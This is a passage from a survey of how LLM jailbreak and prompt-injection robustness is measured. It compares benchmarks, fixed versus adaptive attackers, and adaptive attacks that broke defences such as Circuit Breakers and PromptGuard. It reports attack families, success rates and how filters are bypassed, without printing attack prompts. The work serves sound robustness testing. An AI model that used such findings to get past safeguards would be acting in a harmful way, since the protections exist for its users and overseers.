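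*AdversariaLLM* shows that software errors can change results as much as research choices do. Correcting tokenization and related formatting mistakes in existing tools raised the ASR of GCG by up to 28% with the same weights, data and algorithm. Some models' chat templates also insert the current date, so the same test sends the target slightly different text on another day. The toolkit therefore saves the exact tokens the target receives at every step. A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the original. This makes each judge easier to reproduce, but laboratories can still choose different ones.

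### Prepared prompts in place of an attacker

Two large benchmarks from 2026 have no attacker model during the test. Every target receives prompts from the same prepared set.

The first comes from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that had earlier published a classification of single-turn attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, took 264 harmful requests in 11 categories and sent them to eight open-weight models, first in their original wording and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They implemented twelve techniques and counted eleven, because the judge could not handle the twelfth. A group of language models scores each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on whether it helps someone carry it out. Rules for each category turn these scores into a verdict. The main result is the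 Resilience Gap,

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

where NVR is the share of replies that do not violate the standard.

Under attack, the share of unsafe replies rose 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller models had an average rise of about 21 points, which implies that the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or refused because they recognised the style of a known jailbreak. An adaptive attacker would have seen those refusals and could have changed its wording.

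The benchmark excludes multi-turn attacks, and each prompt gets one reply in a fresh session. MLCommons keeps the prompts, the code, the exact techniques and the models in its judge secret so that developers cannot train against them. Authorised reviewers can inspect the material, but only MLCommons can run the test on a new target, which in effect keeps the attack constant.

Even so, Maple, Yucel and colleagues used one of the targets, Qwen2.5-7B, to develop the attacks. It was one of three models on which they tested settings for each technique, and they also used it to help write the prompts for one attack. They warn that this may have inflated the model's gap. The trained attacker in *Not All Turns Matter* posed a similar problem.

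FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, built the other benchmark, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It combines 67 techniques into 1,500 attack variants, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. Six of the techniques are follow-up messages, so some variants have a second turn, but the attack set is still static because the target receives the same follow-up whatever it answered. The 360 harmful requests cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The benchmark first tests each variant on a small sample of these requests, then runs only the variants that do well enough on the full set.

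Three evaluators, all using GPT-5.4-mini, must agree before a reply counts as a success. In a check against 600 human labels, they wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless replies as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. The judge is therefore cautious, which suits a test with this many attempts.

The leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks, meaning variants that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. It then estimates what an attacker would spend to find one by random search.

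| Target | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives the last two costs as statistical lower bounds. A cost in dollars is easy to understand, but it depends on more than the target's robustness. Finding a universal jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much for Gemini as for Grok, but Grok had only 3.5 times as many of them, so other inputs to the estimate must account for the rest of the difference. The cost also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. About 6% of the random variants were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's, so someone with that expertise would usually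 need only one or two tries.

The two strongest models tie at zero, so the leaderboard cannot show which is more robust. Timm and colleagues expect this, noting that static attacks tend to plateau against the most robust targets and that adaptive attacks can do better. They left adaptive attacks for a later version because running a search against each live target would have cost too much at this scale.

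### Single prompts and conversations on the same models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran both kinds of test on 15 commercial models. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. These are some of the results:

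| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

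With 466 attacks, the margin of error is at most about 4.5 points, so chance does not explain these differences. They are large enough to change the models' ranking. Nova 2 Lite did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. The target's settings also matter, since turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn rate between the two Grok rows.

The cause of the differences is less clear. Conley and Chang conclude that resisting single prompts and resisting conversations are separate properties. But the conversations also gave the attacker more replies, as in *AutoAdv*, which could explain part of the increases but can't explain the drops. The drops may have more to do with the single prompts, which came from a collection that deliberately includes prompts with high success rates. The Nova models may be weak against that collection. The two tests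 also sort their material into different categories, and nothing indicates that they contain the same requests.

The choice of strategy affected success rates less than the choice of target model. Conley and Chang grouped the multi-turn attacks into five families. Averaged over the models, the families' success rates ranged only from 20% to 30%, while within each family the weakest and strongest models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. This mildly supports using a reference attacker with a single strategy, although success rates against individual models did vary between families.

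Another laboratory could not repeat the test because Conley and Chang do not name the attacker model, the turn limit or the judge. They also took the success labels from Cisco's existing pipeline without rechecking them. It is unclear what they count as a conversation. They report 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation, which is close to the number of strategy families. A "conversation" may therefore be one objective that the attacker pursued once with each strategy. If the attacks were instead successive attempts within one dialogue, the ASR would be a rate per attempt, and the chance of jailbreaking a model over a whole dialogue would be higher.

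### Fifteen attempts at a target without memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) specifies its attacker much more fully. The benchmark mainly tests prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the target is processing for someone else. In each of the 21 scenarios, the target has an ordinary job, such as reviewing code or assessing suppliers, and the attacker writes part of the input. A program then checks the output for a specific violation, such as giving one supplier a security score of at least 70.

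Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. With five runs per scenario for each of the nine pairings, this came to 945 runs. The attacker had up to 15 rounds, saw the target's earlier replies and the program's feedback, and stopped at its first success. Jain and colleagues then counted how many runs had succeeded by each round:

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
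|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that scored only the first message would have found all three models almost immune. The rates were still rising when the attacks ended, so 15 rounds do not give a ceiling either. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% for an evaluation of the same size and design, presumably because they later revised the checks.)

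The program's checks are repeatable, but the choice of check affects the ranking. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole output for protected information, including text inside refusals, the rates became 15.2% for Opus, 10.8% for GPT-5.4 and 22.2% for Gemini. Opus went from looking slightly safer than GPT-5.4 to looking less safe, though neither gap is statistically significant.

In the benchmark's standard test, each attack is a series of up to 15 single-turn conversations, despite the "multi-turn" in its title. The target starts afresh in every round, and only the attacker has a record of earlier rounds.

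Two further experiments show how much memory matters on each side. In the first, with a limit of 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 runs when they could see their earlier attempts and in none when they could not. Repetition alone achieved very little in these scenarios. However, the experiment covered only three scenarios, and the data are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10% for attackers that could not see their earlier attempts.

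The second experiment, with Opus as the attacker, also gave the target a memory, which turned the rounds into a real conversation. Jain and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for the attacker, one for separate sessions and one for a continuing conversation, and tried each with both kinds of target:

| Attacker's instructions | Target without memory | Target with memory |
|---|---|---|
| For separate sessions | 57.4% | 31.5% |
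| For one continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

Under the first set of instructions, the attacker succeeded less often when the target had a memory. When the instructions matched the situation, the attacker succeeded in 57.4% of runs with fresh starts and 14.8% of runs in a conversation. Multi-turn jailbreak research usually assumes that a conversation helps the attacker, but here it seems to have hindered it. However, the instructions also differed between these two conditions, and those for conversations may just have been worse. Against the target without memory, changing the instructions lowered the same attacker model's success rate from 57.4% to 3.7%.

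The attacker model also mattered about as much as the target. Across all three targets, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its attacks, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the success rate was 6.7% against each of the GPT-5.4 and Gemini targets. With Gemini as the attacker, it was still 6.7% against GPT-5.4 but rose to 22.9% against Gemini.

Jain and colleagues report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. This overstates how well the attackers complement each other, because any difference in wording makes an input distinct, so the combined counts are the sums of the individual counts. Their detailed results show that the best single attacker broke 7 scenarios on Opus, 8 on GPT-5.4 and 9 on Gemini, while all three together broke 7, 9 and 12, using three times as many runs.

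### How close these come to a reference attacker

The table sets these tests beside MT-JailBench, as Zhang and colleagues ran it with a fixed budget.

| Benchmark or toolkit | Conversations | Attacker model | Instructions | Budget | Stopping rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* | No | Varies by attack | Varies by attack | Varies by attack | Varies by attack | Fixed classifier |
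| *JailbreakBench* | No | User's choice | User's choice | No limit, queries reported | User's choice | Fixed, Llama 3 70B |
| *Jailbreak Foundry* | 5 of 30 attacks | From each paper | From each paper | From each paper | From each paper | Fixed, GPT-4o |
| *AdversariaLLM* | 2 of 12 attacks | User's choice | Supplied with each attack | User's choice, logged | User's choice | Choice of 13 |
| MLCommons v1.0 | No | None during the test | Fixed prompts, secret | One reply per prompt | After one reply | Fixed, partly secret |
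| FAR.AI leaderboard | Scripted follow-ups only | None during the test | Fixed variants | 1,500 variants | Drops weak variants in stages | Fixed, GPT-5.4-mini |
| Cisco's paired tests | Yes | Not named | Five strategy families | Not stated | Not stated | Not named |
| *Adaptive Adversaries* | Only in a side experiment | Three fixed models | Fixed | 15 rounds | First success | Fixed program |
| MT-JailBench | Yes | Fixed, Qwen2.5-32B | Varies by attack | 10 interactions | Varies by attack, within the cap | Three fixed judges |

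Of these benchmarks and toolkits, only *Adaptive Adversaries* fixes every part of an adaptive attacker. But it could not serve as a reference for multi-turn jailbreaks, because its standard target has no memory and its scenarios mostly concern injected instructions and leaked information. Its three attackers are also commercial models, and the transcripts provide no independent confirmation of which revision of each model answered.

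MT-JailBench comes closest to a reference attacker for actual conversations, because it fixes the attacker model, the cap on interactions and the judges. But it contains five attacks, so someone would have to choose one and freeze its prompts and control rules. They would also have to replace the GPT-4o judges with a model that laboratories can store.

Much of the remaining work has already been done elsewhere. *Fair ASR* has rules for counting target calls, and *AdversariaLLM* already logs Crescendo runs in enough detail to repeat them on open-weight targets. But nobody has settled on one combination and got several laboratories to run it unchanged.

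## Fixed reference attackers against adaptive attackers

Laboratories will agree on a reference attacker only if they think it is worth having, and many security researchers don't think it is. They want someone to study each defence and build an attack against it, because real attackers would do the same.

The two sides are trying to measure different things. Write $\mathrm{ASR}(T,a)$ for the success rate of attacker $a$ against target $T$, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all attackers that the threat model allows. A reference attacker $a_0$ gives $\mathrm{ASR}(T,a_0)$. Security researchers care about the worst case:

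$$V(T)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{ASR}(T,a)$$

Nobody can compute $V(T)$, because nobody can try every attacker. But any permitted attacker gives a lower bound, $\mathrm{ASR}(T,a_0)\le V(T)$, if we ignore judge errors and sampling noise. A reference attacker applies the same procedure to every target, but its bound may be very loose. An adaptive attacker should get closer to $V(T)$, but how close depends on the target and the tester.

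### The argument for a fixed attacker

The argument starts from the need to use the same instrument on every target. Beyer and colleagues ran several versions of GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, all of them reasonable attempts to implement the same attack. With a system message in place, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the chat template, the numerical precision and the rule for filtering out unusable characters. Without the system message, it fell to 47%. If such details can move one attack by 14 points, two separately built attacks can't reveal a modest difference between targets. (Some of these settings belong to the target, so a reference test has to fix them too.)

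One objection to a fixed attacker is that it may be a harder test for some targets than for others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) warns that no attack is strongest against every model, and that the best attack on one model may do much worse on another. The reversal between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in MT-JailBench is an example. Supporters of a fixed attacker can accept this if they claim only to measure how well the targets resist that attacker.

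A fixed attacker also takes little effort to reuse. A laboratory can run a stored configuration on a new target without a specialist, whereas an adaptive attack has to be designed anew for each defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used a subset of 40 cases for its adaptive comparison because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have required too many resources.

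Passing a simple test does not prove that a target is safe, and critics argue that such tests encourage false confidence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use. A failure is still informative, because if a simple attacker succeeds on 80% of behaviours, a more elaborate one isn't needed to show that the target is weak.

The last advantage of a fixed attacker is that it makes progress in model robustness visible. If its attack success rate is 70% on this year's models and 40% on next year's, the attacker can't be the reason for the drop. With adaptive attackers, a steady 90% could mean that models have not improved, or that both models and attackers have. The best-known example of a fixed attack used this way is in image classification.

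### How AutoAttack became a standard test

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel, for example at 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every permitted alteration. An attack tries only some of those alterations, so the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

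The most popular attack, PGD, repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The tester had to choose the step size, and a poor choice could make a weak classifier look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a version that removes this choice. It starts with large steps. If progress has slowed at a set checkpoint, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

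Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of the new PGD that measure the classifier's error in two different ways. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, because each attack can miss weaknesses that another finds. On one classifier, the first PGD version left accuracy at 89% and the second reduced it to zero.

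Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points. It also changed the ranking of 25 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The classifier with the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7%, scored 36.5% under AutoAttack and came 17th. The classifier that ranked first under AutoAttack scored 59.5%, close to its published 62.5%.

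In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on this test and ran AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted figures. By 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry had reached 66.6%, 7 points above the best model Croce and Hein had tested under the same attack and limit. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind.

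The leaderboard excluded three kinds of defence:

- Classifiers whose gradients are zero, because gradient-based attacks then have nothing to follow.
- Classifiers with random components, because their answers can change between runs and the randomness weakens standard attacks.
- Classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each image, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

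Croce and colleagues explain that the designs they excluded often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. They acknowledge that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable results to wider coverage. AutoAttack's success as a standard therefore depended partly on leaving out defences that it could not test properly. A jailbreak benchmark could hardly do the same, because commercial models' answers vary randomly between runs and the models often have filters that the tester can't inspect.

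RobustBench also allowed adaptive attacks to correct its results. It lists the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found next to the AutoAttack score. AutoAttack reduced one classifier's published accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done over 10 points better than the gradient-based attacks, even though it had less information about the classifier. They reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks.

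A multi-turn test could include a similar warning. If simply repeating a harmful request succeeds more often than the reference attacker does with the same number of target calls, the attacker is probably unsuited to that target.

### Why the precedent transfers poorly

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares robustness testing for image models and language models, and finds that several things that made the image tests work are missing for language models.

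Research on image attacks has an agreed limit on the attacker's input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers required changes to an image to be small because an altered picture of a cat is only an interesting attack if it still shows a cat. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so there is no similar reason to restrict the prompt. A budget of 20 target calls limits how often the attacker may try, but not what it may write. The set $\mathcal{A}$ therefore remains enormous, and a fixed attacker explores very little of it.

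Automated attacks are also weaker on text than on images. An image attack can follow gradients through small changes in pixel values, and with full access to an undefended classifier, it could generally break the classifier completely. Text consists of separate tokens, and the number of possible messages grows exponentially with their length. When Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025, automated attacks typically fell well short of a 100% success rate even against undefended language models. Attackers have improved since then, and CrescendoX reached 99% against one current model. But when an automated attacker succeeds only 10% of the time, there is still no good way to tell whether the target is robust or the attacker has missed its weakness.

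In image classification, testers could sanity-check an attack by removing the limit on how much it could alter the image and running it again. Since the attack could now replace the whole image, it should succeed almost every time. If it didn't, the test was faulty or the defence was only obstructing the attack. Jailbreak tests have no such limit to remove, and Schwinn and colleagues observe that even unconstrained attacks on language models needed considerable manual effort to succeed.

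Some of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend also apply to a reference attacker. A larger budget should raise its success rate, and it should succeed against a similar model without the defence. All three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran on a base model passed the second check. Passing that check would show that the software works and that the attacker can pursue a harmful request, but not that the attacker is strong enough to find the weaknesses of a well-defended model.

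Schwinn and colleagues also expected cost to deter outsiders from retesting language-model defences as often as they had retested image defences, more than 50 of which had been broken by later attacks. A large retest appeared eight months later, but it took 14 authors, several of them at major AI companies, and a competition with more than 500 participants.

Despite these problems, Schwinn and colleagues want more standardisation, with public leaderboards and simpler tasks. For instance, a developer could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and they would not need a judge. Schwinn and colleagues also give the main objection, that simple tasks can miss weaknesses that matter in practice. People have found simple rewordings that bypassed most leading models after automated attacks had missed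 the problem.

### Six requirements for a jailbreak equivalent

In June 2026, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, wrote that jailbreak research still had no equivalent of AutoAttack. They list six properties that one would need:

- **Efficiency.** The total cost is low, including any training of the attacker, the search for prompts, the target's replies and the judging.
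- **Knowledge and access.** The attack works from outside, without the target's weights.
- **Transferability.** An attack developed on some models and harmful requests also works on others.
- **Harmfulness.** The attack produces seriously harmful replies, not borderline ones, and keeps improving with more computation.
- **Applicability.** It needs little manual work, little engineering and few calls to the target.
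- **Adaptability.** It adjusts to different defences, including systems that combine a model with filters.

Some of these requirements conflict. An attacker learns about an unfamiliar defence mainly by querying it, so an attack that adapts well tends to need more target calls. The list also omits reproducibility. Another laboratory must be able to run a reference attack and get about the same result, but an attack could meet all six requirements and still rely on a commercial model that its provider may soon withdraw.

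Limbach and colleagues distinguish "adaptive" from "adapting" attacks. A person designs an adaptive attack by hand for a specific defence, while an adapting attack adjusts itself using signals from the target. The researchers aim for the second kind because redesigning an attack by hand for every target takes too much work. Their attack, which trains a model to write jailbreak prompts, was the strongest against most of the models they tested.

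AutoAttack adapted to each classifier by changing its step sizes according to the classifier's response. An online attacker can also adapt to its target and still serve as a reference attacker, because its configuration stays fixed. An attacker that retrains its weights on each target is harder to classify, because each target faces a different attacker model even when the training procedure is identical. Under the definition used here, it is an adaptive attacker, although a laboratory could run it without inventing anything new.

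### The argument for adaptive attackers

Carlini and colleagues start by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as is standard in computer security, where researchers do not expect a design to stay secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to adapt again. A reference attacker can't meet this definition, because its designers finish it before they see the target.

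Kim and colleagues' purple experiments rest on the other main premise, that a defence has to withstand every permitted attack. Carlini and colleagues illustrate how little failed attempts can prove using the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while someone who deliberately looks for it may find it quickly.

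*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 image defences from leading conferences and found a way around every one, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. One defence mixed each image with others before classifying it. Its designers measured about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, barely above the classifier's 42.5% without the defence.

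Tramèr and colleagues also state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. This applies to any reference attacker, however strong. AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences. It only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They recommend that papers on new defences concentrate on adaptive attacks and put other attacks in an appendix.

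Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this approach to language models. They retested 12 defences and got attack success rates above 90% on most of them. The designers of most of the 12 had reported rates near zero. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. They checked all the successful attacks by hand.

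| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO | Changes to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Extra training | 100% |
| StruQ | Extra training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Extra training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
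| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Over 80%, measured as accuracy on the attacker's task |

With a static attack set, the rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign, so static tests had missed nearly all of the weakness in these defences. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and most of the others protect against prompt injection. The table is therefore stronger evidence about how to test defences than about how often multi-turn jailbreaks succeed.

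Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They used the test from each original paper where they could, and the targets, tasks and attack methods differ. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is safer than PromptGuard.

They also assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take. But the operator of a service that suspends suspicious accounts may care about what an attacker can achieve in 20 target calls, which an attack with no practical limit doesn't show. Any adaptive result without a budget has the same limitation. The tester can avoid it by fixing the budget and adapting only the attack.

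### Training against a known attacker

Once a reference attacker is public, developers can train their models to resist it. An early example is the R2D2 defence in *HarmBench*, which trains a model against GCG prompts and keeps updating them during training. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of behaviours against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. But *HarmBench* reports weaker protection against some other attacks, so a leaderboard that used only GCG would have exaggerated the model's robustness.

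The model trained with R2D2 was still more robust than the same model without it against every attack in the test. So if a developer trains against a reference attacker and the ASR falls, part of the improvement may carry over to other attackers, but the reference score alone can't show how much. For example, if the ASR falls from 60% to 10% under the reference attacker but only from 60% to 50% under an attacker the developer has never seen, most of the 50-point gain is specific to the reference attacker.

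This problem is hard to avoid because the open weights that let any laboratory repeat the test also let any developer generate as many practice conversations as they want. It could also happen by accident if published benchmark transcripts end up in a later model's training data. Beyer and colleagues show a related effect, in which a model looks more robust if its safety training used requests similar to those in the test set. They suggest regularly releasing new held-out test sets.

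New behaviours would not solve the problem if the model has learned to recognise the attacker's style. Keeping the attacker secret would help more, as MLCommons does with its prompts, but outsiders couldn't repeat the test. Replacing the attacker every year would also help, but evaluators would have to rerun old targets to keep the results comparable.

Adaptive attackers largely avoid this problem because the tester designs the attack after the developer has finished training. This advantage lasts only until the attack is published. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. A reused attack is no longer adaptive, and a developer can prepare for it like any other known attack.

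### How much of an adaptive result is the tester's skill

The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on both the target and the tester's skill. For one of the 13 defences, Tramèr and colleagues at first thought the designers had done everything right and expected the defence to survive. But the designers' attack wasted effort on fooling several detectors when only one mattered. Correcting this reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence.

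Circuit Breakers has a similar history. The original testers reached the wrong conclusion with an attack that was mostly right. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that later researchers made three modifications to that attack and got a success rate of 100% on both released models.

Different adaptive tests of the same defence can also give different results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, and the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached success rates of 71% against PIGuard, 76% to 95% against MELON, and 96% against MetaSecAlign. Someone who read only the first study would have thought these defences much stronger. The two studies used different underlying models and test cases, so the attackers' skill may not explain the whole gap.

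In the first study, the highest success rate per defence on Qwen3-4B rose on average from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues found much larger gaps, so no standard correction can turn a static result into an adaptive one.

The differences matter most when researchers compare targets. Suppose an adaptive tester reaches a 90% success rate on one model and 40% on another. Both numbers are lower bounds on the worst case, so the second model's worst case could be 95% if the tester missed a stronger attack. A reference attacker has the same limitation for comparing worst cases, but its results show which target better resisted the same attacker, whereas adaptive results may come from different attacks. *APEX* (2026), an evaluation of defences for AI agents, optimised each attack against one defence and used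 the resulting version only on that defence. This is good adaptive practice, but the defences may have faced different attacks as a result.

Testers can reduce this problem by giving each target the same amount of expert time, computation and access. They could also automate the adaptation. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but that was before AI agents could write and test code. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether agents can break image defences on their own. Two of the methods that Nasr and colleagues used were largely automatic, although people still chose which one to apply to each defence. If an agent can also make that choice, a laboratory could fix the agent and its budget and let it design a new attack for every target. The results would still depend on the agent's skill, but every target would face the same agent.

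### Which claims each attacker can support

A successful attack by either a fixed or an adaptive attacker proves that the target is vulnerable, provided the judge was right that the replies were harmful. The two kinds of attacker differ in what else their results can show.

| Claim | Reference attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The target is vulnerable under the stated conditions | Yes, if the attack succeeds | Yes, if the attack succeeds, and more likely to find the weakness |
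| Target A resists a specified attacker better than target B | Yes, if the difference is larger than the measurement error | Not if the attack changes between targets |
| Target A has a lower worst-case success rate than target B | No | Only weak evidence, even with equal effort |
| Newer models resist a specified attacker better than older ones | Yes, but the gain may come from training against it | Not if the attackers have changed as well |
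| A defence holds up against someone who knows how it works | No | Some evidence, if a serious attempt fails |
| No permitted attack works | No | No |

Developers can therefore use a reference attacker to check that an update has not weakened a model, as long as the update did not involve training against that attacker. A developer who advertises a new defence needs adaptive tests, preferably by outsiders, because the claim covers attackers who will study the defence. A failed adaptive attack is stronger evidence for the defence when the testers knew more about it, worked on it longer and succeeded with the same method on an undefended version of the model.

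## One reference attacker, a panel, or two tiers

Testing with a reference attacker can show which of two targets resists that attacker better. Leaderboard readers usually hope that any other reasonable attacker would also rank the targets in the same order. Zhang and colleagues published a comparison that can be used to test whether it would.

They ran three multi-turn attacks on 21 targets. Two were Crescendo and X-Teaming. The third was CrescendoX, which writes its messages as Crescendo does but takes its rules for revising and retrying them from X-Teaming. All three used the same attacker model, the same 159 behaviours, a limit of 20 target calls and the same five-point judge. CrescendoX had the highest ASR on 19 of the 21 targets. These are the results in percent for eight of them:

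| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 | 25.2 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 23.3 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9 | 40.3 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9 | 47.8 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7 | 62.3 | 81.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4 | 96.2 | 99.4 |

### How far the three attackers agree

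The three attackers produce similar rankings of the 21 targets. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, is between 0.87 and 0.89 for each pair of attackers. Any of the three would separate Claude Haiku 4.5 from Ministral 3 8B. But 28 of the 210 pairs of targets switch order between Crescendo and X-Teaming.

Chance explains some of these changes. GPT-5 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Crescendo and much less safe under X-Teaming. The standard error of the difference between two rates, each measured on 159 behaviours, is

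$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{159}}$$

Under Crescendo, there is no clear difference between the models. GPT-5 is ahead by 5.7 points with a standard error of 5.0, so the 95% interval runs from a 16-point advantage for GPT-5 to a 4-point advantage for Claude. Claude is ahead under both other attackers. Its lead is 14.2 points under CrescendoX (standard error 5.2) and 29.6 points under X-Teaming (standard error 4.0), and chance can't explain the X-Teaming result.

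The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, although both targets faced the same behaviours. In its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI compares models with the exact McNemar test, a paired test that excludes items on which both models had the same result and checks whether the rest split evenly. Crescendo succeeded on 40 behaviours against GPT-5 and 49 against Claude. If the 40 were all among the 49, the two targets would disagree on nine behaviours, all in the same direction, and the p-value would be 0.004. If the two groups had no behaviours in common, the p-value would be about 0.4. The published rates don't show how much the groups overlap, so either case is possible.

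Repeat runs would help as well. Crescendo reached 73.0% on Llama 3 70B in an earlier experiment with a limit of ten calls, but 68.6% in this one with 20 calls. Extra calls should not make an attack weaker, so the difference of seven behaviours is probably run-to-run noise.

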